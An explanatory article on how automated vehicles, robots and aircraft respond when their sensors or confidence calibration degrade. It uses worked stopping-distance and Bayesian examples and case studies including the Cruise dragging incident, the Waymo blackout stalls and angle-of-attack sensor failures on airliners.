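# How AI systems behave when their sensors or calibration are degraded: failing safe or acting with unwarranted confidence

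## What degraded sensing, confidence and fail-safe behaviour mean

Automated cars, mobile robots, drones and many industrial machines act on what their sensors measure. Software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into an estimate of the surroundings, and other software uses that estimate to choose a movement. Learned models, which engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule, now do much of the estimating and a growing part of the choosing.

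Degraded input is sensor data that is noisy, obscured, missing, out of date or misaligned compared with what the designers assumed. Causes include mud on a lens, a loose cable, a frozen video feed and a bent mounting bracket. A system that receives such data may slow down, stop, hand control to a person or decline to answer. It may also carry on exactly as it would with good data. Whether that does any harm depends on what the lost data would have shown.

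### Low sun, from the lens to the brakes

When a car drives west on a clear evening with the sun just above the road ahead, part of its forward camera's image sensor can saturate. The pixels there reach their maximum value and record nothing about that part of the scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists missed targets among the consequences of direct sunlight. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) reports that glare hides lane markings most when the sun lines up with the road, that white lines and dashed lines are especially affected, and that a wet surface can reflect enough light to hide the markings completely.

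The image then goes to a perception model, typically a neural network that outputs a list of objects with a position, a label and a score for each. Software merges these lists over time and across sensors into a world model, a term used in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022). A pedestrian standing in the saturated patch produces no entry, so that stretch of road is empty in the world model.

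The last stage, the planner, picks a speed and a path. Molloy and McDermid point out that it has to treat the world model as ground truth because it has nothing else to check the model against. A planner with no defects can therefore drive the car into the pedestrian if the world model is wrong.

Safety engineers have separate words for these steps. In ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, a fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail, an error is a gap between a measured or computed value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. If a cracked lens causes a car to miss a pedestrian and not brake, the crack is the fault, the missed detection is the error and the lack of braking is the failure. Low sun is harder to classify in these terms because nothing in the camera is broken. Possenti and colleagues place it under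 a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards from equipment that works as built but is inadequate for the conditions. A self-test that looks for broken parts will therefore pass a dazzled camera.

The effect can also be abrupt. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulated car approaching a stop sign with the sun directly ahead, where small changes in the sun's height could greatly affect perception. The researchers had also altered the sign to confuse the detector, so the result does not isolate the effect of glare.

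### Five kinds of impairment

Possenti and colleagues sort impairments by root cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Sorting by cause is useful for repairing the sensor. Sorting by symptom is better for judging how a system responds, because the perception software receives only the sensor data and no information about the cause. Impairments fall into five kinds when sorted by symptom.

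Noisy or obscured data arrive on time and in full but contain less information. Low sun, fog and a dirty lens can all cause this. In *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps*, Tsai (2026) found that severe glare on an indoor robot's depth camera raised the share of missing readings from 1.2% to 45.2% and the share of wildly wrong readings from 0.5% to 27.6%.

Data can also be missing, as when a cable works loose, a driver program crashes or the lower half of an image never arrives. Software can detect this easily if someone has written a check for it. Without that check, the software treats an empty lidar scan as a scan with no obstacles in it.

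Frozen or late data are harder to detect because each frame looks perfect on its own. Possenti and colleagues published a fault-injection toolkit, software that corrupts sensor recordings so that engineers can study how a system responds. It imitates a crashed camera by repeating the last good frame. It also delays frames by up to 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 20 metres.

Misaligned data come from a sensor that has moved. If a camera's mount turns by one degree, an object 50 metres ahead appears about 0.9 metres to one side of its true position, which can be enough to shift a cyclist out of the car's path in the world model. Possenti and colleagues call slow drift particularly insidious because the system keeps operating while its sensors' readings become less consistent with one another.

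The fifth kind is the loss of an aid such as a map or a satellite position. A tunnel can block the satellite signal, or roadworks can make the stored map wrong. The software may then be unable to work out which lane the car is in, even if every camera is working.

One event can affect several sensors at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Strong light that overexposes a camera can also shorten a lidar's range and make its measurements sparser. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a set of experiments on Baidu's Apollo driving software, therefore injects those two faults together. Adding a second camera that points the same way does not help against strong sunlight. Adding radar works better because, as Gadd notes in *Handling change during operation*, lighting does not affect it.

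### Two meanings of calibration

Calibration has two technical senses in this field. Sensor calibration is the set of measured settings, such as a camera's position and angle on a vehicle, that are used to convert raw readings into true quantities. A technician can restore it in a workshop. Confidence calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy on a given kind of input. In a well-calibrated model, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. This is a statistical property, so no single answer can confirm or refute it.

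Sensor calibration and confidence calibration can fail independently. Suppose the camera facing the low sun is exactly where the factory mounted it, and its detector labels 100 objects with 90% confidence but gets only 60 right. The sensor calibration is perfect, but the stated confidence is 30 percentage points too high. Now suppose the day is clear but the camera's mount is off by one degree. The detector labels 100 objects as pedestrians with 90% confidence, and 90 of them are pedestrians. Its confidence in the labels is well calibrated, but it gets the position of every object wrong. The confidence scores don't reflect this error because they apply only to the labels.

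Confidence calibration also depends on conditions, so a model that is well calibrated in daylight can be poorly calibrated in glare. Molloy and McDermid distinguish three sources of uncertainty in a learned model: how well the model fits its task, how poor the input data are, and whether the model is being used outside its intended scope. Low sun adds uncertainty by degrading the input data and, if the training images contained little glare, by taking the model outside that scope. They also note that learned models are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in training.

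### Confidence as a number and as conduct

Confidence can mean a number that a model outputs, such as 93% certainty that an object is a pedestrian, an example from Molloy and McDermid. Some systems output no such number or write it only to an internal log, and a bystander can judge the vehicle only by what it does. In this behavioural sense, a car that holds its speed in fog is acting confidently, whether or not it computes a number.

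Conduct is measurable too. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, uses a standard formula for the distance a machine needs to stop:

stopping distance = vτ + v²/(2a) + margin

Here v is the speed, τ the delay between sensing and braking, and a the deceleration the brakes can deliver. At 90 km/h (25 metres per second), with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 65 metres to stop, before adding any safety margin. If fog limits reliable sensing to 40 metres, that speed is safe only if the 25 metres beyond are clear, and the car has no reliable measurement of them. American railway rules apply the same reasoning. eCFR's *Part 236*, the federal regulation on signals, defines restricted speed, regardless of how sure the driver feels, as one that permits stopping within half the range of vision, up to a limit of 20 miles per hour.

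A system's reported confidence may not match how cautiously it acts. A detector may pass a confidence score of 40% to a planner that ignores scores, and the car drives on. A much simpler system with no confidence scores may slow down whenever its rain sensor is wet.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and silent failure

In a fail-safe design, a fault leads to a state with little risk. Railway signalling is the classic example. Under the eCFR rules, nearly all control circuits that affect train safety must follow the closed-circuit principle, under which current flows in normal operation and any interruption puts the equipment in its most restrictive condition. A cut wire or a flat battery therefore produces a stop signal without any component having to diagnose the fault. A broken rail has the same effect because the detection circuit runs through the rails.

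Even this arrangement, which uses no AI, can leave a signal clear with a train on the track when its input is degraded. The circuit detects a train because the train's wheels connect the two rails electrically, and rust, sand or grease can prevent that contact. The regulation requires other safeguards wherever railways know of such conditions.

Unlike a dead wire, a dazzled camera still sends a full frame of pixels, and a perception model will compute an output from it. To make such a system fail-safe, designers have to add a way to detect the degradation, and the system is then protected only against degradation it detects.

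Stopping immediately can be dangerous, for example when a robot is carrying a heavy load or keeping its balance, as *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out. A fail-operational system therefore keeps working after a fault, perhaps at reduced ability. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what reduced ability can mean: a lower speed, a smaller workspace, a disabled skill, a load set down, or a move to a minimal risk condition. For a driving system, that condition is the stable, stopped state it seeks when it cannot continue its trip. The autonomous racing car in *Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) switches between normal driving, reduced speed and emergency braking. It runs several checks in parallel on its position and motion estimates, and the most cautious result decides the mode.

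A silent failure is one that nothing in the system's output reveals. Or, who runs a company in this field, describes a machine that acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong or incomplete picture of the world, without any software crash. In his example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, but only 0.8 metres are reliably clear. An outdated map shows the aisle as free. The planner proposes a shortcut, the motor controller accepts the command because it treats the map as valid, and the robot takes it. By the same stopping-distance formula, slowing to 1 metre per second would have cut the distance to 0.76 metres. Under Or's formal definition, acting on insufficient evidence counts as a silent failure even if the aisle turns out to be empty.

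Two related uses of "silent" can mislead. Possenti and colleagues use "silent failure" for cases where a crashed driver program stops a sensor's data, which a simple check may well catch. In computing, a "fail-silent" component is a desirable one that gives either a correct output or none.

### Detection and behaviour: four combinations

Detecting a degradation and changing behaviour can each happen without the other. In the table below, "changed" means that the system behaved differently from how it would have in the same scene with good data.

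| | Behaviour changed | Behaviour unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Degradation detected** | A racing car's checks on its sensors and estimates fail, and it cuts its speed or brakes (*Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence*). | A robot's diagnostics register a fault they cannot classify, and the robot continues a risky task as before, a practice that *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against. |
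| **Degradation not detected** | Glare puts phantom obstacles into an indoor robot's map, and the robot stops (Tsai). | A yellowish tint makes driving software classify a yellow traffic light as green, and the simulated car drives through (*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*). |

A system that detects degraded sensing but doesn't change its behaviour is usually defective. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that diagnosis is useful only when it triggers an appropriate physical response. Similarly, an alert to a human driver, such as Tesla's degradation warnings, achieves nothing unless the driver acts on it. But a system may also carry on because it has dealt with the problem. Tsai added a small network that scores the reliability of every depth pixel and keeps those scoring below 0.3 out of the obstacle map. Under severe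 glare, this cut the share of missing readings in the data the map accepted from 45.2% to 5.4%, so a robot with that filter has good reason to keep moving. Gadd argues that even where no such remedy exists, a system benefits hugely from registering that conditions have changed.

A system can act cautiously without detecting that its sensors are degraded, and this is easy to mistake for good design. Without the filter, Tsai's robot made 0.12 emergency stops per 10 metres in normal light and 6.84 under severe glare. It stopped because the glare had added obstacles to its map, just as it would have stopped for real ones. A fault that erased obstacles would have sent it forward. In the Apollo experiments, one type of camera fault produced both outcomes. With a reddish tint, the software classified a green light as red and the car stopped, while a yellowish tint sent it through a yellow light.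 Accidental caution can also be dangerous. Molloy and McDermid observe that a car that brakes for an obstacle that does not exist may cause the vehicle behind to run into it.

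## Choosing the safe response to an unreliable reading

Suppose the car heading into low sun has a check that correctly flags its forward camera as unreliable. The planner can keep driving on radar and lidar, slow down, stop, or prompt a person to take over. Software that produces answers rather than movements, such as a model that looks for cracks in inspection photographs, can also withhold an answer, which engineers call abstention.

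Abstention works less well in a moving vehicle, because when the system omits an uncertain detection of a pedestrian from its world model, the planner treats that space as empty road. Omitting uncertain detections makes the vehicle safer only if the world model can mark space as "unknown" and the planner has a rule for handling such space.

| Response | Makes sense when | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
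| Continue on other sensors | Another sensor covers the same area and works on a different principle | The same sunlight has also thinned the lidar data |
| Slow down | The car can then stop within the distance it still senses reliably | Traffic behind does not expect it |
| Stop | The stopping place is safer than the road ahead | The vehicle blocks a junction or a fire engine |
| Hand over | A person is ready and has better information than the machine | Nobody responds in time, or many machines ask at once |
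| Decline to answer | Someone else can decide without hurry | Other software treats the silence as "all clear" |

### Does the lost information matter?

The safe response depends largely on whether the missing data affect what the machine is about to do. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) describes a risk estimator based on this idea. When a monitor reports a perception failure, the estimator constructs a plausible alternative version of the surroundings and compares how dangerous the planned path would be in each version. A small error that changes whether the path is safe therefore gets a higher risk score than a large error about something far from the path. On the NuPlan benchmark, the estimator doubled the best competing method's F1 score, a measure that rewards catching dangerous failures and penalises false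 alarms.

A blurred image can be good enough for one decision but not for another. Fränzle and Hein (2024), in *Safer Than Perception*, give the example of a car that may need to swerve into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Detecting any part of the obstacle is enough to show that the car has to go round it, whether the software labels it a tyre or a bin. But every part of the oncoming lane has to be empty, so missing a single motorcycle makes the manoeuvre unsafe. Fränzle and Hein note that detection rates often drop below two-thirds in poor visibility.

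### How much a degraded reading should count

Flagging a camera as unreliable leaves open how far to discount it. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Finite Reliability Representations*, analyse a simple model of a degrading sensor:

O_λ = (1−λ)O_0 + λq

Here O_0 is the probability that a healthy sensor gives each reading in each state of the world. q describes readings that don't depend on the world, such as the constant "clear" from a blinded camera. λ is the share of readings that come from q, from 0 for a healthy sensor to 1 for a useless one. Yoon and Kim prove that this degradation multiplies the sensor's power to tell two situations apart by exactly (1−λ), because the λq part is the same in both situations and cancels when their reading probabilities are subtracted.

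An invented example shows what this does to a decision. An obstacle is in the car's path 5% of the time. A healthy sensor says "clear" in 1% of the cases with an obstacle and in 99% of those without. A blinded one always says "clear". If a and b are the chances of a "clear" reading with and without an obstacle, Bayes' rule gives

P(obstacle after "clear") = 0.05a / (0.05a + 0.95b)

For the healthy sensor, a is 0.01 and b is 0.99, so the answer is 0.05%. At λ = 0.8, a rises to 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 = 0.802 and b to 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 = 0.998, so the answer is 4.1%, close to the 5% one would assume with no sensor.

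Whether 4.1% is a lot depends on the costs. Say that a collision costs 1,000 times as much as a needless slowdown, and that slowing down always prevents the collision. The planner should then slow down whenever

P(obstacle) × 1,000 > P(no obstacle) × 1

| λ | Chance of an obstacle after "clear" | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of slowing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.53 | 1.00 | Continue |
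| 0.01 | 0.11% | 1.06 | 1.00 | Slow down |
| 0.1 | 0.58% | 5.8 | 0.99 | Slow down |
| 0.8 | 4.1% | 40.6 | 0.96 | Slow down |
| 1 | 5% | 50 | 0.95 | Slow down |

Unwarranted confidence here means using the 0.05% from the first row when λ is really 0.8. The planner's arithmetic would be correct, but its estimate of the danger would be nearly 80 times too low.

The switch from continuing to slowing comes at a λ of only about 0.9%. A sensor that is blind for one reading in a hundred already calls for slowing, though most people would consider it to be working, because the healthy sensor missed so few obstacles that even rare blindness doubles the misses.

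An "obstacle" reading, on the other hand, is as reliable from the degraded sensor as from the healthy one. The blinded sensor never produces one, so the chance that an obstacle is really there is still 84% at λ = 0.8. But the degraded sensor reports only 20% of obstacles instead of 99%. A designer who discounts all of a dazzled camera's readings equally would throw away its few good warnings.

Taking more readings may not help either, because low sun affects consecutive frames together. If there is an 80% chance that the camera is blind for the whole second, ten "clear" readings in a row leave the risk at 4.1%, whereas they would lower it to 0.6% if each reading had its own separate 80% chance of being blind. Adding a radar with the healthy sensor's error rates does help. If it also reads "clear", the risk falls to 0.04% and continuing is again the better choice, assuming the radar's errors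 are unrelated to the camera's.

These results all depend on how much worse a collision is than a needless slowdown. If it were 2,000 times as bad instead of 1,000, the car should slow down even when a healthy sensor reads "clear". At λ = 0.8, continuing would make sense only if the ratio were below about 24. Counting a needless slowdown as a loss of one unit is plausible only for a gentle one on an open road, since stopping dead in a junction is considerably worse.

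### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines the standard terms for these responses in road vehicles. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a person could drive). Fallback is the response when a relevant system fails or the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for. Either a person resumes driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a stable stop, called the minimal risk condition.

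Who responds to a failure depends on the level of driving automation. In J3016's example of a Level 1 steering aid that loses a camera, the feature displays a warning and switches off at once, so the driver has to steer immediately. A Level 3 system drives by itself but relies on a person who can take over. When one of its radars fails, it asks that person to intervene and keeps driving at a reduced speed for several seconds. A Level 4 system has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself. If the person in a Level 3 car never responds, or a failure completely disables the automation, a separate vehicle function may stop the car in its path. J3016 calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as fallback.

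The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) says that Level 3 needs a human to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction, while Level 4 doesn't need one to mitigate risk. It also warns that it is not a safety standard. That matters because the term "minimal risk condition" implies more safety than the definition requires. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) points out that the condition only has to be stable and stopped, and the risk doesn't have to be the lowest available.

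Unlike J3016, which is only descriptive, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is binding. It governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways. The car issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over, and if the driver does not respond, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre that ends at a standstill. As soon as it issues the demand, the car must also suspend whatever the driver was watching on its built-in displays. Amendments listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes. With the same delay and braking as in the earlier stopping-distance example, a car needs about 31 metres to stop from 60 km/h, the limit for the first such cars, and about 127 metres from 130 km/h. A loss of sensing range that was harmless under the old limit could therefore be dangerous under the new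 one.

The right kind of stop varies with the place and the fault. In *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, a car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classifies the manoeuvres, and its two simplest types are a straight stop and an in-lane stop. The more useful the stopping place, the more the vehicle has to perceive to reach it. A straight stop needs little more than brakes, but for an in-lane stop the vehicle also has to detect the lane. J3016 mentions Level 3 cars that can pull over by themselves only when there is an obstacle-free shoulder, which some sensor has to confirm.

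An aircraft can't simply stop in flight. Its crew or automation has to keep flying on the remaining instruments until it reaches a runway, so its designers have to make it fail-operational, meaning able to keep working after a fault. A car on a bridge or in a tunnel may similarly have to keep driving for a short time before it can stop safely.

### Cruise, October 2023: a fallback that could not see

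On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. Koopman reconstructed what followed from an external investigation that Cruise had commissioned. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. One-twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over and reach a minimal risk condition. The pedestrian was underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

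Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, confirms the sequence and explains the decision. The software was designed to pull out of traffic after some types of collision and stay where it was after others. It classified this one as a side impact, so it pulled over. The Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023) gives the same distance of about 20 feet.

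Koopman traces the misclassification partly to the sensors' blind zone. The car's body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar at the moment of impact, and the software had already been losing track of her. One side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure, and the dazzled camera was not broken either.

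A much cruder signal cut the dragging short. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, which made the left front wheel spin, and the software responded to the wheel slip by slowing the car to a stop, without ever registering a person. Without the wheel-slip check, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless cars and changed it so that a car would stay put in such a case. It estimated that without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests more generally that a car should wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. The timeline supports this, since remote staff were watching the car's video and listening to its audio within five seconds of the impact,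 when the car was already pulling over.

### Waymo, December 2025: a stop that blocked the street

Waiting for remote confirmation caused its own trouble in the same city two years later. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported driverless taxis stopping mid-ride across the city. The taxis had lost the aid of the traffic signals, but their cameras had not failed.

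Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo says it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small.

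CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections and says about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for the company's whole fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 2,500 vehicles, or roughly 35 per worker. That ratio is adequate as long as cars need help at unrelated times. In a blackout they need it at the same time, which causes a common-cause failure in the fallback rather than in the sensors. CBS News also reports that the mobile network failed and cut cars off from the company, a cause Waymo's own account doesn't mention.

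Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. to say one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In a later filing, Waymo said it knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand. None of these accounts mentions an injury caused by a stalled car.

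Each car's decision to pause was reasonable on its own. If 63 is anywhere near complete, the cars got stuck at fewer than one dark signal in a hundred. The disruption came from many cars pausing in the same streets, and a commentary by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, observes that some of the taxis were blocking one another. A rule that assigns a small fixed penalty to each needless stop doesn't account for this. Waymo has since sent its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in gridlock again on the Fourth of July and that the mayor asked for statewide rules on major events and emergencies.

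### How much caution is enough

The case for caution is that wrongly carrying on does much more harm than wrongly slowing down, and that a designer rarely knows λ. In the worked example, an error of one percentage point in λ was enough to reverse the decision. Slowing down is also fairly safe even when it is a mistake, because it shortens the stopping distance, makes any collision less severe and leaves every other option open.

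The argument against too much caution is strongest when the cautious response is to stop. 4brad's *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures*, a blog post on self-driving cars, calculates the risk of driving a car that has become 100 times more dangerous because a part failed. Driving a quarter of a mile in that state to get off the road carries the same risk as 25 ordinary miles, which people accept every day. The factor of 100 is an assumption, and the argument fails if the degradation is worse than the car's software estimates. In a comment under the post, a reader raises the opposite concern about false alarms, which is that waiting at the roadside for another car is tolerable on a commute but not for someone trying to get out of New Orleans.

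Two experts drew opposite lessons from the San Francisco blackout. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, thinks less human intervention would make the cars safer. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the government should regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. The 7,000 crossings support Riggs's view on dark signals, since traffic law already has a rule for them and the cars could mostly follow it. The crossings are little evidence about the moments after a collision, when the software's picture of the scene may be wrong and no simple rule applies. Few cars are likely to need help after a collision at the same time, so remote checks in those cases would need few operators.

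Over-caution can also drive users away. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes Level 3 cars that until recently drove themselves only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. They deactivated regularly and disappointed their buyers. BMW is dropping its system from the 7 Series this year, and Mercedes-Benz is expected to do the same with the S-Class. S&P Global also blames an extra cost of €6,000 to €7,000, the manufacturers' liability and slow regulation, so this is weak evidence that caution alone drove customers away, and it is more about what people buy than what they switch off. Buyers are instead choosing hands-free Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise constantly and be ready to take over from immediately.

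## How conventional instruments check themselves

A planner can slow down for a dazzled camera only if some check has flagged the camera as unreliable. Airliners and satellite-navigation receivers have had such checks for decades. Their software compares sensors with one another, compares a reading with the value expected from physics, or calculates how wrong a position could be. These checks don't need a learned model, and engineers can state exactly what each one assumes. Several aircraft have crashed when an assumption failed or the check was missing.

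### One, two or three sensors

The angle of attack is the angle at which the oncoming air meets an aircraft. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. Airliners measure the angle with small vanes on the fuselage that turn with the airflow.

Software that reads a single vane has nothing to compare it with. With two vanes, it can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it has to stop using both. With three, it can take the middle value. If the readings are 4.1°, 4.3° and 25°, it uses 4.3°, whereas the average would be 11.1°. The middle value stays within the range of the two working vanes' readings, however wrong the third is.

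The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but its MCAS software used only one at a time. MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left vane that read about 21° too high. Indonesia's investigators traced the error to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people.

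In March 2019 the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed just after take-off, MCAS acted on the false readings, and 157 people died. Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In*, a blog post on the crash, reports that the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, believed an object, most likely a bird, had broken the sensor's vane. Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical defect.

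On both flights the right-hand vane was working, so even a simple comparison of the two vanes would have exposed the fault. Boeing's redesign compares their readings and disables MCAS when they differ by more than 5.5°. Switching it off is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. An essential function needs a third sensor or some other way to tell which reading is right.

### XL Airways 888T: two wrong sensors against one right one

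Voting fails when two sensors are wrong in the same way. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan in France for a check flight. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensor vanes. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), an account by two BEA investigators, describes how water got into two of the three sensors, froze during the cruise and locked them at matching values.

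The Flight Safety Foundation gives those values as 4.2° and 3.7°, both normal for cruising flight. The sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other and the monitoring software gave no warning, according to the official findings, which Albright reprints on a website for pilots.

The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, explains the voting logic on the A321, a longer version of the same aircraft. The flight computers average all three angles and reject any sensor whose reading is too far from the average. Unless they have rejected sensor 1 or sensor 2, they use only those two for further calculations.

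Suppose sensors 1 and 2 are stuck at 4° while the true angle, which sensor 3 measures correctly, rises to 16°. The average of the three readings is 8°, which is 4° from each stuck reading and 8° from the correct one. The correct reading is always twice as far from the average as two readings stuck at the same value, so it crosses the rejection threshold first. The computers on Flight 888T discarded the one correct reading in this way.

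The crew then slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet to demonstrate the automatic protection against stalling, but it never activated. According to Albright's reprint, the software derived the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays from the stuck angles, and those minimums fell as the aircraft slowed. The displays therefore kept showing a margin that no longer existed.

A stall warning sounded at 99 knots, triggered by sensor 3, even though the computers had excluded that sensor's reading from their protections. The captain added thrust and pushed the nose down. But the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, fully nose-up, and ten seconds after the warning the flight controls changed to a mode without automatic trim. None of the pilots responded to the message to trim by hand. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning, and all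 seven people on board died.

Six years later, in November 2014, the same fault made an A321 dive with 109 people on board. The BFU reports that two of its vanes froze at about 4.5° during the climb out of Bilbao. The angle at which stall protection activates falls as an aircraft speeds up, and when that angle reached 4.2°, below the frozen reading, the computers responded to a stall that was not happening. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the commander stopped it by pulling hard on the stick. About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one still working.

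The fault message was also for sensor 3. The crew switched off its data unit, saw no change and switched it back on. Technicians on the ground then looked at all three values and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. About 55 minutes after the dive began, the crew switched off unit 2, which deactivated the false protection. The data needed for the right diagnosis had been on board throughout, but the voting rule could only check which sensors agreed.

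### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A different check caught the frozen sensors on Flight 888T. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, since a wing at a given speed and angle supports a known weight. Another computer subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. The two results differed, and a display showed the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight. According to the findings in Albright's reprint, the crew did not notice it.

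A prediction of this kind might also have prevented the crash of a Superjet, a Russian regional airliner, in July 2024. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Superjet’s erroneous angle-of-attack readings traced to swapped overlay plates* attributes the crash to a mix-up of the left and right sensor plates during maintenance. According to Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Sukhoi Superjet 100-95LR near Apraksino*, the mix-up caused both primary air-data systems to give readings that were far too high. The stall protection put the aircraft into a dive, and all three people on board died.

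The Interstate Aviation Committee's investigation page, *RRJ-95LR-100 RA-89049 12.07.2024* (2024), records that before the dive the aircraft was flying almost level with its nose 5–6° up, while the measured angle of attack was 10–11°. In level flight through still air, the pitch angle and the angle of attack should be equal. Comparing them would have revealed an error of about 5°, which was hidden because the two systems agreed.

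Navigation software often does this continuously with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that alternates between predicting a quantity and correcting the prediction with a new reading. Suppose a robot's filter predicts that a wall is 100 metres away. It expects readings to differ from predictions with a standard deviation of 2 metres, a figure that covers both the sensor's noise and the prediction's own uncertainty. The sensor reads 107 metres. The filter divides the difference by the standard deviation and squares the result:

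((107 − 100) / 2)² = 3.5² = 12.25

If the errors follow a bell curve, a healthy sensor's value exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time. Since 12.25 is above that limit, the filter rejects the reading and keeps its prediction. It accepts any reading within 5.15 metres of the prediction. Because the filter also rejects 1% of healthy readings, engineers usually require several rejections before they declare the sensor faulty.

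### How a slow drift passes the test

The test catches a jump but can miss a drift, because every accepted reading shifts the next prediction. Say the robot is parked exactly 100 metres from the wall, and its sensor's error grows by 0.2 metres per update. The filter moves its estimate 20% of the way towards each reading, a typical correction. If e is the difference between reading and prediction, then

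next e = 0.8e + 0.2

The 0.8e is the error left after the last correction, and the 0.2 is the new drift. The error settles at 1 metre, where 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The table leaves out random noise to show the effect of the drift alone.

| Updates | Sensor's error | Error of the filter's estimate | Squared normalised difference (limit 6.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 m | 0.04 m | 0.01 |
| 10 | 2.0 m | 1.3 m | 0.20 |
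| 50 | 10.0 m | 9.2 m | 0.25 |
| 100 | 20.0 m | 19.2 m | 0.25 |

A sudden error of 7 metres fails the test, but a gradual error of 20 metres passes easily. With ordinary noise added, the filter would reject about 2% of the drifting sensor's readings instead of 1%, a difference few engineers would notice. Throughout the drift, the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.8 metres for its estimate.

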